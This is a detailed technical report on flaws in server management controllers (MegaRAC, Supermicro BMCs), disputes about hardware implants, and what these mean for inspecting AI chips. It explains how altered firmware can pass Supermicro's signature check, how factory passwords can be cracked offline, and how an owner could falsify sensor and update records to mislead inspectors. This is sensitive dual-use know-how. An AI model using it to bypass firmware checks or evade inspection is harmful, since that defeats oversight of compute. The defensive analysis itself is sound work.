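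MegaRAC may still have new flaws. In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* listed MegaRAC among eight families of BMC products affected by its latest findings. Moore, the company's founder, presented 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, and his team had drafted 35 notices for eight of those vendors. Some of those notices may not be public yet. A flaw in a server maker's adaptation of MegaRAC could also appear under that maker's name instead of AMI's.

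In one of Moore's MegaRAC findings, which he marks as already known, the BMC relies on proof of identity that a stranger can produce, as in the earlier login flaws. Redfish can identify a caller by a digital certificate instead of a password, and the BMC accepts the certificate if a trusted private key signed it. AMI included such a private key in firmware that anyone can download, so anyone who extracts the key can sign a certificate that the BMC will accept. AMI could have left the private key out of the firmware, because a BMC needs only the matching public key to check a certificate.

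Moore's scans also found 1,138 devices that still used the default password for AMI and ASRock controllers, which is printed in the manual. An intruder could log in to any of them without exploiting a software flaw.

More findings are likely, because searching firmware for flaws has become easier. Moore's team used AI language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in a month. Most of the leads were wrong or impossible to confirm, and people still had to test the rest on emulators and real servers. An intruder could use the same methods, and so could an owner looking for a way to change what the BMC reports. Patching is unlikely to keep pace. In a 2026 podcast, Eclypsium was still uncertain how many MegaRAC controllers lacked the existing fixes.

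## Supermicro: flaws in the check on the controller's own firmware

An owner can make a BMC report false sensor readings by installing altered firmware, but Supermicro designed its BMCs to reject firmware that the company had not signed. Until January 2026, researchers could bypass this check on more than 100 board models. It took Supermicro three rounds of fixes to block the bypass.

Alexander Tereshkin, of NVIDIA's offensive security team, found the original flaw. Binarly, a company that sells software for finding flaws in firmware, then found four related ones. Supermicro confirmed all of them, so the evidence does not come from Binarly alone.

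### How a BMC should check a new image

BMC firmware arrives as a single file, the image, which contains the BMC's whole operating system. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how Supermicro's BMCs check an image before installing it:

1. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from its own flash memory.
2. It calculates a hash of the regions of the new image that Supermicro signed.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature in the image matches this hash.
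4. If they match, it writes the new image to its flash memory.

The signature doesn't cover every region of the image, because some regions hold settings. The BMC therefore needs a list of the signed regions before it can calculate the hash. Supermicro's design error was to put that list in a table inside the uploaded image, so the contents of the upload determined which regions the BMC treated as signed.

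A toy image with three regions shows the consequence. Region 1 holds the table, region 2 holds the program the BMC runs, and region 3 is spare. Supermicro's table, *T*, lists regions 1 and 2 as signed, so Supermicro signs the hash of *T* followed by its program, *P*.

An attacker writes a different table, *T′*, which lists only region 3 as signed. The attacker copies *T* and *P* into region 3 and puts a different program, *Q*, in region 2.

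| Image | Region 1 (table) | Region 2 (program) | Region 3 (spare) | What the BMC hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's | *T* | *P* | Empty | *T*, *P* | Accepted |
| Attacker's | *T′* | *Q* | *T*, *P* | *T*, *P* | Accepted |

The BMC hashes the same data in both cases, so Supermicro's genuine signature matches. The BMC then runs *Q*, which Supermicro never signed. The attacker needs neither Supermicro's private key nor a weakness in the cryptography.

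### Three rounds of fixes

Supermicro's products use two kinds of table, and both had the same design error. One, which this section calls the region map, lists all regions and marks the signed ones. The other, the signing table, lists only the signed regions.

| Fix released | Flaws it addressed | What the BMC now required | What this did not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Regions only in approved positions, and only certain ones marked as signed | That the table was Supermicro's |
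| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 (region map) and CVE-2025-6198 (signing table) | The table in its expected position, and a listed region that included that position | That the hash covered the whole table |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 (region map) and CVE-2025-12007 (signing table) | The table inside the signed content, and the other regions in approved positions | Ivanov found no remaining gap in the check itself |

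The flaw Tereshkin found was the basic one in the toy example. The BMC searched the uploaded image for a region map and used the first one it found, which could be the attacker's. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) describes an emulator test in which the BMC accepted an altered image and ran the researchers' program. A scan of Binarly's firmware collection found hundreds of affected Supermicro products.

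Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for January 2025 covers two more flaws, both in the code that reads the firmware image. This code did not check the length of certain fields, the same kind of mistake as in MegaRAC's login code. Adding a length check fixed each flaw, and neither recurred.

The first fix for the signature check restricted what a region map could contain, but the BMC still accepted maps that Supermicro had not written. By May 2025, Binarly had produced a map that met the new restrictions but still made the BMC hash the wrong data, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-7937.

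Binarly also examined the X13SEM-F, a newer board that uses the signing table, and found that it had no such restrictions (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro had listed the board among those repaired in January 2025, with a firmware version lower than the one in which Ivanov found the flaw. That notice gave a single fixed version for three flaws, so it may have referred to the length checks. A verifier therefore cannot treat a version number at or above the one in a security notice as proof that the BMC checks signatures properly.

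After the September 2025 fix, the BMC required the table to be in its usual place and to list a region that included that place. However, Ivanov (2026) explains in *Have you patched?* that the listed region did not have to contain the whole table, or even count as signed in the region map. Supermicro had also removed the January restrictions when it added the new ones, so attackers could again list regions in unusual positions. Binarly reported both new bypasses on 16 October, a month after Supermicro announced the fix.

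In the toy example, the September rules required *T′* to be in region 1 and to refer to region 1. The table could meet both requirements without including the whole region in the signed content, and the BMC would still hash the copies in region 3.

The January 2026 fix requires the table to list all of region 1 as signed. If the attacker tries *T′* and *Q* again, the hash now includes *T′*, so the check fails because Supermicro signed *T* followed by *P*. To pass, region 1 would have to contain *T*. But *T* lists region 2 as signed, so region 2 would have to contain *P*. The BMC therefore accepts only Supermicro's table and program, each in the place where the BMC uses it, whatever the attacker puts in region 3.

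Supermicro achieved the same result more simply on the X13SEM-F. The signing table can now contain only two entries, both in fixed positions, which together cover every important part of the image.

Supermicro's first two fixes blocked particular features of the altered images that researchers had sent, such as a region in an odd place. The check needed to ensure that the hash includes everything the BMC will run and everything it uses to decide what to hash, and neither fix did this. Another Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, already had a safer design, in which the list of signed regions is part of the BMC's existing code, so an uploaded image cannot change it. Supermicro's products contained at least three versions of the check, and the soundest was not the most widely used.

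### Access an attacker needs first

To upload an image, an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or, according to Binarly, to the host. Supermicro rated the severity of the flaws at 7.2 out of 10, a score that would be higher if the attack didn't require high privileges. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), an entry in the main public register of flaws, includes a second score of 8.4 for CVE-2025-12007, based on the assumption that an attacker with local access needs no privileges.

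The requirement offers some protection against an outside intruder, but it can be bypassed. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an attacker could trick an administrator into installing an altered image. Signature checks exist partly to prevent this, because an administrator cannot tell by looking at an image whether it is genuine.

An intruder may also be able to work out the password. Supermicro gives each new BMC a random password of ten capital letters, printed on a sticker on the case. There are about 141 trillion (26^10) such passwords, too many to try on the login page, but the old IPMI weakness that NVIDIA's team used against MegaRAC lets an attacker test guesses on another computer. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports an estimate by Lava, an Israeli security company, that eight GPUs could try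 every possible password in about an hour.

Lava tested two servers at an American GPU server rental company whose policy allows such tests, and recovered the factory passwords of both. The servers had X13DEM boards, which Supermicro lists as affected by CVE-2025-12007. If such a server lacked the January 2026 fix, an intruder could use the password to permanently alter its firmware. Lava stopped after recovering the passwords.

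Supermicro had also tried to stop its BMCs from leaking the password-derived values that make such guessing possible. Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that the company added a fixed password to do this, but Moore found that attackers could use that password to get past the login.

Installing altered firmware requires the administrator password, which an owner subject to export controls already has. The owner could use such firmware to falsify the BMC's sensor readings, inventory and update records, but not a statement signed with a GPU's key. An owner who never updated the BMC on an affected board can still install altered firmware.

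Some of the affected boards are for AI servers. Both the September and January lists include the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro identifies elsewhere as a product for AMD's MI300X, a GPU that competes with NVIDIA's H100.

### What the root of trust checks at start-up

The signature check described so far runs only when somebody installs an image through the BMC, so an attacker who writes to the flash memory another way avoids it. A root of trust should catch this by checking the firmware again each time the BMC starts. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* defines its root of trust as a combination of start-up checks, update checks, automatic recovery and protection against rollback.

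Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) works out the intended sequence from the firmware of another board, the R12SPD-R:

1. Permanent code in the BMC's chip checks a small bootloader, the program that begins the start-up process.
2. The small bootloader checks the main bootloader.
3. The main bootloader checks the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and the files it needs.

The X13SEM-F lacked the last of these checks. Ivanov installed an altered kernel on a real board, and it ran, even though Supermicro's documentation says the board has a root of trust. The BMC had checked only the two bootloaders, which an attacker rarely needs to change because the kernel controls nearly everything the BMC does after startup.

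By contrast, the X12STL-F has the safer update check, but Supermicro had not switched on the root of trust that the board's Aspeed chip supports. Binarly used a programmer, a device that writes directly to a flash chip, to write untrusted firmware, and the BMC ran it. This requires opening the server, which would put off most intruders, but an owner can do it in the server room with no witnesses.

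Two further weaknesses remained after the January 2026 fix. The first is that, on the X13SEM-F, Supermicro added the new check to a library in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the old check ran in a separate, protected environment. An attacker with root access to the ordinary system could therefore bypass the new check and face only the old, flawed one. Ivanov could not tell why Supermicro had put the new check there. If the board still checks only its bootloaders at start-up, an attacker who briefly gained root access could install firmware that remains after that access ends.

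The requirement for root access became less reassuring in July 2026, when Supermicro disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-3821, with a severity score of 8.8. *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026), a notice from the German server seller Thomas-Krenn, says the flaw lets an authorised user run code on the BMC through one of its management services. Owners are authorised users of their own machines, so they could use it, though the notice does not say whether the code runs as root.

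The other weakness is that Supermicro signed the repaired firmware with the same key as before, so its older, flawed releases still have valid signatures. Ivanov tried to reinstall them on both types of board and failed, but only because they store the kernel and other regions in positions that the new check does not allow. Two of his colleagues, Matrosov and Pagani (2026), warn in their conference talk *Broken Trust* that downgrades may become possible again. This would happen if a future release allowed the old positions.

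Before the fix, it was easy to roll the firmware back to an older version. In 2025 Ivanov moved an X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 back to 01.02.33, although Supermicro's definition of a root of trust includes rollback prevention. The Open Compute Project requires a way to revoke firmware that its maker has already signed. Changing the signing key would have revoked all the flawed releases at once, if the BMC stopped accepting the old key.

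Some boards need an intermediate release, which Supermicro calls transition firmware, before they can install the January fix. Supermicro tells customers to use the transition firmware only for upgrading. A verifier should test whether a repaired BMC will accept it again, since it might allow the flawed versions to be reinstalled.

### Supermicro's replies

In response to Binarly, Supermicro acknowledged the five flaws in the signature check, assigned each a CVE number and published updated firmware. It wrote in each notice that it knew of no malicious use.

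Supermicro rejected an earlier complaint about the start-up checks on the R12SPD-R. In 2024, Binarly found that the checks would accept signatures made with any of several keys, one of which was named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Companies use test keys during development and often guard them less carefully than the keys for finished products. Binarly listed 28 Supermicro devices as affected, and in some other firmware images it found bootloaders that Supermicro had signed with the test key.

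Supermicro replied that the test key was strong, that it restricted access to the private half, and that the BMC first checks the whole image with a production key. If so, somebody with the test key could not install anything, because the image would fail that first check. Matrosov and Pagani (2024), in *PKfail*, agreed that the test key was strong and had not leaked. They considered the production-key check possible but unproven, and they disputed that Supermicro protected the test key as carefully as its production keys. The test key is valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production key in the same image.

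A few months later, Supermicro disclosed CVE-2024-10237, a flaw that let an altered image pass the signature check. Ivanov connected this kind of flaw to the test key in 2025, when the X13SEM-F still had the test-key problem. Supermicro's defence of the test key depended on the production-key check working, and he had just shown that such a check could fail. The case for removing the test key is therefore stronger than in 2024, although nobody has shown that an outsider has the matching private key.

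There is little evidence that attackers have used the five flaws. GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) contains two conflicting assessments of CVE-2025-7937. CISA recorded no exploitation on 20 September 2025, but five days later KEVIntel, a private database, listed the flaw as exploited. GCVE gives this 70% confidence. The entry names no victim and describes no attack, so it adds little to Supermicro's statement. An owner who altered their own BMC would have no reason to report it to any of these organizations.

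### Cloudborne and iLOBleed

Two earlier cases show what altered BMC firmware can do once installed. Eclypsium demonstrated the first, Cloudborne, in 2019. Its researchers rented a whole server, built on Supermicro hardware, from IBM's cloud service. They changed one bit of the BMC's firmware without affecting how it worked, and created an extra BMC account. Then they returned the server and rented machines until they got the same one back, identifying it by its serial numbers.

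IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. A malicious customer could have left working code in the BMC and used it to attack the next customer. Supermicro's BMCs of that period generally did not check firmware signatures, as Eclypsium had reported the year before, so the researchers had no such check to defeat. IBM rated the problem low in severity, which Eclypsium disputed. IBM said it would reinstall the BMC's firmware, clear its logs and change its passwords between customers.

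Reinstalling the firmware would have removed Eclypsium's harmless change, but it might not remove malicious code written to survive reinstallation if the new image goes through the BMC itself. A BMC running the attacker's code can discard the image, and the code that should check signatures is part of the firmware that the attacker has replaced.

iLOBleed did this in real attacks. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, described it in December 2021 after finding it in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controller. Besides wiping disks, it reported blocked updates as successful and displayed their version numbers. Amnpardaz noticed that the login page still had the design of the older version, which gave the program away. The attackers could have avoided this by copying the new page. Help Net Security still listed iLOBleed among the dangers of exposed controllers in July 2026.

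Cloudborne demonstrated, with a harmless change, that altered firmware could pass from one customer to the next. iLOBleed was a working program that attackers had installed on servers in use, and it shows that hiding an update failure is practical. But the attackers wanted to destroy data, which attracts attention. A regulated owner would want the BMC to look normal for years, which would give inspectors fewer reasons to examine it.

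HPE's next controller, iLO 5, introduced a root of trust in the chip that checks the controller's firmware at start-up. Supermicro's X13SEM-F also had a root of trust but still ran an altered kernel, which is a reason to ask what such a feature covers on each board.

To find out what a BMC is running, an inspector could read the flash chip with a separate device and compare the signed regions with the maker's published image. The inspector should not rely on the BMC's version number or update log. Looking at the board would not be enough either, because altered firmware adds no parts to it, whereas a disputed 2018 report described extra chips on Supermicro's boards.

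## The disputed 2018 report of implanted chips on Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had hidden spy chips on Supermicro's server boards and that the chips worked through the BMC. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and nobody has since publicly shown an altered board or a photograph of one. Researchers have shown that such a chip could work, but the public evidence does not establish that the reported chips existed, and it counts strongly against the claim that they reached dozens of companies.

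### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley wrote Bloomberg's article "The Big Hack". The firmware researcher Trammell Hudson quotes its main claims in *Modchips of the State* (2018), a talk about whether the attack could work. According to Bloomberg's sources, agents from a unit of the People's Liberation Army inserted the chips while subcontractors in China were making the boards. The article described the chips as not much bigger than a grain of rice and similar in appearance to signal conditioning couplers, which are small, simple components. One person who had seen pictures of the chips said some were thin enough to fit between the layers of the circuit board.

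Bloomberg wrote that the chips were connected to the BMC and opened a hidden way into any network that included the altered machines, but it gave few other technical details. The only evidence of the chip's supposed location is an animation that accompanied the article. Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, analyzed the animation in *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper. He found that it showed a Supermicro B1DRi board, with the chip in an unused space between the BMC and the flash memory that probably holds the BMC's firmware. He cautioned that the animation might be only an artist's impression.

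Markettos also worked out how a chip in that position might act:

1. The BMC starts and reads its firmware from the flash memory.
2. The implant changes some of the data on its way to the BMC.
3. The changed data makes the BMC load a different operating system over the network, if its start-up program allows this.
4. The BMC, now running the attacker's software, reads and alters the server's main memory and sends data out.

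Bloomberg's sources said the attack affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank, government contractors and Apple. Apple had supposedly found the chips in the summer of 2015 and told the FBI. Amazon had supposedly learned of them while buying Elemental, a company that used Supermicro servers, and later found more in a data centre in Beijing.

All the sources for these claims were anonymous. They included six current or former national security officials, three senior people at Apple and two at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In a statement printed by Fortune (2018), Bloomberg said it had conducted more than 100 interviews and that 17 people had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". This wording does not show how many of the 17 knew about the chips themselves, or how many had seen one.

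Bloomberg then published a follow-up about a different implant, citing the security executive Yossi Appleboum by name. Appleboum was unhappy with the article, according to ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*. He said he had told Bloomberg that the problem affected many manufacturers and that somebody had probably tampered with the servers during shipping. His account supports a general concern about hardware tampering, but not the claim about Supermicro's factories.

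### What the 2021 report added

Robertson and Riley returned to the subject on 12 February 2021 with "The Long Hack", for which they had spoken to more than 50 people. "The Long Hack" describes three main incidents, only one of which involves an added chip. Pixel Envy (2021), a technology blog critical of both articles, quotes it at length.

| Year | What Bloomberg reported | Means of attack |
|---|---|---|
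| 2010 | The US Defense Department found thousands of servers sending military network data to China | Code hidden in the chips that start the machine |
| 2014 | Chinese hackers entered Intel's network through one server | Malware downloaded from Supermicro's update site |
| 2015 | The FBI warned several companies about altered Supermicro servers | An extra chip containing malicious code |

The new article also moved the suspected tampering closer to Supermicro. In 2018, Bloomberg had placed it in subcontractors' factories, but now six former officials said Chinese intelligence seemed to have infiltrated the team that worked on Supermicro's BIOS. Investigators had found the same unusual code in servers from different factories, which suggested that somebody had added it during design. Bloomberg reported no evidence that Supermicro's executives knew. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer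 Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a further claim that the FBI began monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers in about 2012 under secret surveillance warrants.

Some sources allowed Bloomberg to name them this time, but neither of the two most relevant claimed to have examined an altered board. Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said two security companies he advised had examined altered boards and told him what they found. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, said a colleague had described the added chips to him in October 2018. Pixel Envy points out that "The Big Hack" appeared the same month, so the colleague may have been repeating the article.

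Executives from ten companies and a city utility told Bloomberg that they had received warnings about Supermicro, but none reported finding a compromised server. Hackett (2021) noted in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* that Bloomberg offered nothing new about Apple or Amazon but did not retract what it had written about them.

### The companies' denials

Apple (2018) said that it had investigated each time Bloomberg asked over the previous year, had never found malicious chips in any server, and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It also disputed details of the report. For example, it said that Topsy, a company it had bought, used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. Apple said it was under no gag order or other duty of confidentiality, though some readers suspected that the government had ordered it to keep quiet.

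In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*, its security chief, Steve Schmidt, wrote that Amazon had commissioned one outside security review of Elemental, which found no altered hardware. Bloomberg had never seen that review. Schmidt also denied that Amazon had found chips in Beijing and sold the equipment there to get rid of them. He wrote that Chinese regulations had required Amazon to transfer the equipment to its local partner.

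These denials are strong evidence because Bloomberg reported that Apple and Amazon had discovered the chips and told the authorities. The companies might have failed to notice altered servers, but after a year of questions, senior staff could hardly be mistaken about whether they had found and reported them. Either Bloomberg was wrong or the companies were lying. Both had a commercial reason to deny an embarrassing breach, but they could have declined to comment, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a deliberate lie could have had serious legal consequences. Neither company could speak for the other reported victims, most of which Bloomberg did not name.

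Supermicro was less well placed to know, because a successful attack would have been hidden from it. It could report only what its inspections had found and what customers and officials had told it. In a letter of 18 October, Supermicro (2018) went further and argued that adding a working chip would be practically impossible, because no outsider had complete knowledge of the board's design. Hudson disagrees, explaining that the relevant parts are standard and that their published data sheets contain what an attacker needs.

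### The security agencies' statements

The official responses differ in strength. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports the first ones, and Supermicro (2021) quotes several later ones.

| Who | Position | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security | No reason to doubt the companies; its secretary later said it had no evidence supporting the article | Reports shared with the department, but perhaps not a secret FBI investigation |
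| UK National Cyber Security Centre | No reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's assessments | Those assessments and British intelligence |
| Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence | Had seen no evidence of tampering with Supermicro's products | Intelligence from all the US agencies he oversaw |
| Christopher Wray, FBI Director | Told officials to "be careful what you read" | Any FBI investigation |
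| NSA | Could not corroborate the 2018 report, and in 2021 could not confirm the newly alleged incident | Its own intelligence, though perhaps not the FBI's files |

Coats's statement carries the most weight because he oversaw the agencies that would have investigated. Wray was even closer to any FBI case, but his remark was a warning, not a denial. Gizmodo Australia, citing Reuters, reports that the FBI's top lawyer at the time had told Apple's chief counsel that the story had no substance.

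Several officials cast doubt on the story. They might have been misleading the public to protect a secret investigation, but they could have protected it by refusing to comment. China also denied the claims, though it would probably have done so even if they were true.

### The outside audit

Supermicro then hired an investigations firm and told customers on 11 December 2018 that the firm had tested a representative sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article and boards bought by companies named in it. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello & Co, citing an unnamed person familiar with the work. Nardello also examined software and design files and looked for unexpected signals leaving the boards.

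The audit is useful evidence against a widespread attack but weak evidence against a small one. Neither Supermicro nor Menn gave the number of boards tested. If a fraction *f* of all boards had an implant, the chance that a random sample of *n* boards would contain none is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A random sample of 100 boards would have a 0.6% chance of missing an implant present on one board in 20, and a 90% chance of missing one present on one board in 1,000.

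The check of the design files has a similar limit. It could reveal a change to Supermicro's own design, but not a change that a factory made to its copy or a chip soldered on during shipping.

### The expert who doubted the story

Joe Fitzpatrick, who teaches hardware security, was one of the few people Bloomberg named in its 2018 report. He had explained to Robertson how implants work in general but knew nothing about the alleged attack. According to Gruber (2018), Fitzpatrick said on the *Risky Business* podcast after publication that the technical details seemed to come from his own theoretical explanations. VICE's *The China stealth hacking report just took a major hit* reports that he had also shared his doubts with the reporters before the article appeared.

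Fitzpatrick published on Securing Hardware a message he had written in September 2017, 13 months before the article. In it, he suggested four ways to attack a server board he had been shown in a photograph, including a device that alters data as the BMC reads its flash memory. He also pointed out an empty space on the board where an implant might go. Bloomberg's animation resembled what he described, and the reporters may have used his ideas to fill gaps in their sources' accounts. Real attackers could equally have chosen that spot because it was obvious, since Hudson would have put an implant there too.

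In the same post, he also wrote that he was confident there was some truth in the story, but that technical details had probably changed as people passed them on. He had no inside information, so his opinion bears mainly on whether the attack made sense. He thought attackers would usually prefer to change the BMC's firmware, which would be cheaper and just as hard to notice.

### Whether such an implant could work

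Hudson built an implant that sits on the wire carrying data from the flash memory to the BMC, in place of a tiny resistor. It has no power supply or clock signal of its own, so it gets its power from the data line and its timing from the data. It can change a 1 to a 0 but not a 0 to a 1.

Hudson's implant can insert a program despite this restriction, because blank flash memory consists entirely of 1s. The implant waits for the BMC to read a blank area in the region that holds the BMC's settings, then changes the bits to form a short program, which the BMC runs. The program in his demonstration only displayed a message to show that it had worked.

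The attack worked about half the time in an emulator, but only about once in 80 attempts on real hardware. The device was also larger than the resistor it would have to replace. Hudson thinks both problems can be solved, and argues that a modern processor could fit in the resistor's 1.2 square millimetres. His demonstration shows that an added part can take control of a BMC, but not that anyone has made a reliable one small enough to hide, or put it on boards in a factory without the manufacturer noticing.

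In 2019, another security researcher, Monta Elkins, demonstrated an easier attack by soldering a cheap microcontroller onto the board of a Cisco firewall. The chip imitated an administrator connecting to the device and gained access. This showed that a skilled person with inexpensive tools could add a useful implant by hand. But the target was not a server, the chip did not use a BMC, and Elkins had physical access to the board.

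Hackaday's *Building A Proof Of Concept Hardware Implant* describes how Nicolas Oberli of Kudelski Security modelled an implant that reaches the host through a network card. A small microcontroller could do this, but Hackaday notes that somebody would still have to attach it to the card inconspicuously.

Manufacturing is the harder part. Markettos concluded that an attacker would have to alter both the board's layout and the instructions for the machines that place its components. According to Hudson, hiding an implant between the board's layers would be harder still, because factories scan the layers and test their electrical connections, and X-rays would reveal the chip. The factory also rarely knows which customer will receive a board, so the attacker would risk sending implants to people who might find them. Hudson thinks spies would do better to intercept a shipment, as leaked documents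 show the NSA has done with Cisco equipment.

### Whether this one existed

Bloomberg's case rests on the number and seniority of its sources. So many people are unlikely to have invented similar stories, and a secret investigation could explain why none of them produced a chip. But the 17 sources may not be independent. If several had heard the same FBI briefing, a mistake in the briefing would appear in all their accounts. The accounts of executives who received warnings in 2015 are good evidence that the FBI was worried about Supermicro, but not that its suspicions were correct.

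The main reason to doubt the report is that nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the attack plausible, but argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that a photograph would already have surfaced if someone had added chips to many boards. One of Bloomberg's sources claimed to have seen pictures, and Janke said that two companies had analysed altered boards. If these accounts are accurate, physical evidence should exist, but Bloomberg published none in 2018 or 2021.

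An attempt to confirm the story independently also failed. A trusted source showed Patrick Gray, host of *Risky Business*, photographs of a suspicious chip, supposedly from a Supermicro board. The source later admitted that the photographs showed other equipment, and Gray published a correction with *A podcast on Bloomberg's absolutely wild Supermicro story* (Gray and Boileau).

The report may have exaggerated a real but smaller incident. Apple guessed that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 case in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and judged the infection accidental. Matt Tait, a security researcher quoted by Pixel Envy, similarly suggested in 2021 that briefings about bad Supermicro firmware had turned into a story about chips. This would account for the FBI warnings and the lack of a specimen, but nobody has confirmed it.

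Bloomberg's refusal to retract the report shows that it still trusts its sources, or at least does not consider them disproved. The refusal does not add to the evidence, because readers cannot check what those sources knew.

No public evidence had settled whether Supermicro boards contained implanted chips by October 2026. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro over alleged export-control violations. Liang (2026) stresses in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the company itself is not a defendant. The case is relevant to whether AI servers reach prohibited buyers, but it is not evidence about implants.

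The report's account of what happened at Apple and Amazon is therefore probably wrong. A few boards belonging to some other organization could still have had implants, but there is no good public evidence of any particular case.

### Whether it was widespread

A large attack would have been much harder to keep secret. Suppose that each altered board independently had a 0.5% chance of reaching somebody who found the chip and published the finding. The chance that none would have become public is 95% for ten boards and 0.7% for 1,000. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but servers pass through repair shops and second-hand dealers, and "The Big Hack" gave thousands of owners a reason to look for the chip.

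Pixel Envy reports that Intel, NASA and the Pentagon continued to buy from Supermicro, and this also counts against a widespread attack. But Prucková notes in *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* that US agencies reportedly bought Supermicro products for unclassified uses, so the purchases do not show complete trust. Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China after the 2018 article. Data Center Dynamics attributes the move to customers' concerns about the reporting, and those concerns would have had the same effect whether or not the reporting was accurate.

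### What follows for chip governance

Even if the story is false, there is almost as much reason to worry about BMCs, because documented flaws in Supermicro's firmware checks let an attacker with administrator access install altered firmware without adding any hardware. "The Big Hack" is the weakest evidence of the danger that policymakers could cite.

A similar dispute could arise under an AI treaty, with anonymous officials making an accusation, companies denying it and neither side producing the hardware. The treaty could reduce this risk by specifying in advance how inspectors would preserve a suspect board and which independent laboratories would examine it.

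If the story is true, or if someone carries out such an attack in future, checking the firmware stored on a board is not enough. An implant like Hudson's leaves the flash memory unchanged and alters the data only as the BMC reads it. An inspector who read the flash with a separate device would find the maker's genuine firmware. Replacing the flash chip with a clean one might not help, because the malicious data is in the implant.

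Signature checks can still help, depending on where they happen. If a separate security chip checks the flash and then lets the main processor read it again, an implant could leave the data alone during the check and change it afterwards. A processor that checks the exact copy it is about to run would detect a change to signed code. The H100 has an on-die check of this kind for its GPU firmware. But a signature usually does not cover settings, and Hudson's implant inserted its program there. An implant could also leave firmware alone and send commands over a shared bus, like the one Chen and Oswald used to change a processor's voltage.

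A server's owner could install an implant more easily than a foreign spy could. The owner has the board, knows which machines matter and does not have to get past a factory's inspections. The main obstacle is the labor of modifying each server by hand, whereas altered BMC firmware can spread over a network. Owners would therefore find implants more attractive as firmware checks improve.

To find an implanted chip, an inspector must know what belongs on the board. Hudson describes a researcher who took apart a Supermicro board and found a component soldered to a test point that seemed out of place. An X-ray showed that it was a harmless inductor. Supermicro leaves spare spaces on its boards for different versions, so an outsider cannot easily tell an unusual part from a malicious one. Inspectors would need the maker's full design and parts list, and X-rays of a known good board to compare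 against. They would have to inspect the board before sealing the server in a tamper-evident enclosure, because the seal would not reveal a chip that was already inside.

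## What a compromised controller does to each chip-level guarantee

A compromised BMC usually cannot forge a GPU's signed messages, but it can nearly always stop them from reaching the verifier, if only by cutting the server's power. The value of a chip-level guarantee therefore depends on what the verifier does when no message arrives and whether the chip keeps working in the meantime.

NVIDIA's current GPUs have authenticated firmware and attestation, and a confidential computing mode that relies on both. Location checks, licences and metering exist mainly as designs, so nobody has tested how well they would withstand a hostile BMC.

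### Confidential computing mode

NVIDIA designed confidential computing mode to hide the data of a company that rents a GPU from whoever runs the machine. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's main processor encrypts so that even the host's administrator cannot read it. The GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with this virtual machine, and a hardware firewall blocks other access to most of the GPU's memory.

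NVIDIA treats the BMC as a threat to this arrangement. According to Nertney, the H100 closes every management path that might reach a customer's data and gives the BMC only anonymous information about the card's health. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeats the claim and extends it to Blackwell, the next GPU generation.

The BMC can still choose the GPU's confidential computing mode. Either the BMC or the host can write the setting to a memory chip attached to the GPU, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers at NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). The setting can be "Off" for normal operation, "On" for full protection, or "DevTools", which lets programmers measure how fast their code runs. A new setting takes effect only when the GPU resets.

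An intruder could therefore use the BMC to switch the protection off between two jobs. The reset would wipe the GPU's memory and keys, so the intruder could not read the first job's data. The second customer would be at risk. The GPU's attestation report records whether the protection is on, but the customer would have no warning unless they checked the report before sending any data.

According to NVIDIA's white papers, encryption stays on in DevTools mode and the GPU only unblocks its performance counters, but NVIDIA's talk lists the protections as off. A verifier should accept only "On" mode.

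The mode doesn't protect against denial of service. If a BMC cuts the power during a job, the customer loses the session keys and any work since the last checkpoint, but the data stays secret. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but doesn't specify whether these include attacks like PMFault, in which software commands cause a physical disturbance. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list countermeasures against such faults among Hopper's features but don't describe them.

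The mode is less useful to a regulator than to a cloud customer, because it hides work from the server's owner, and a regulated owner may be running its own models. It could even make inspection harder, because it disables the GPU's performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing, and gives the BMC less information than usual. An owner could switch the mode on for legitimate reasons and still deprive an inspector of evidence. Doing so would slow jobs that move a lot of data, since encrypted transfers between the main processor and the GPU run at about 4 GB per second on the H100, according to Nertney.

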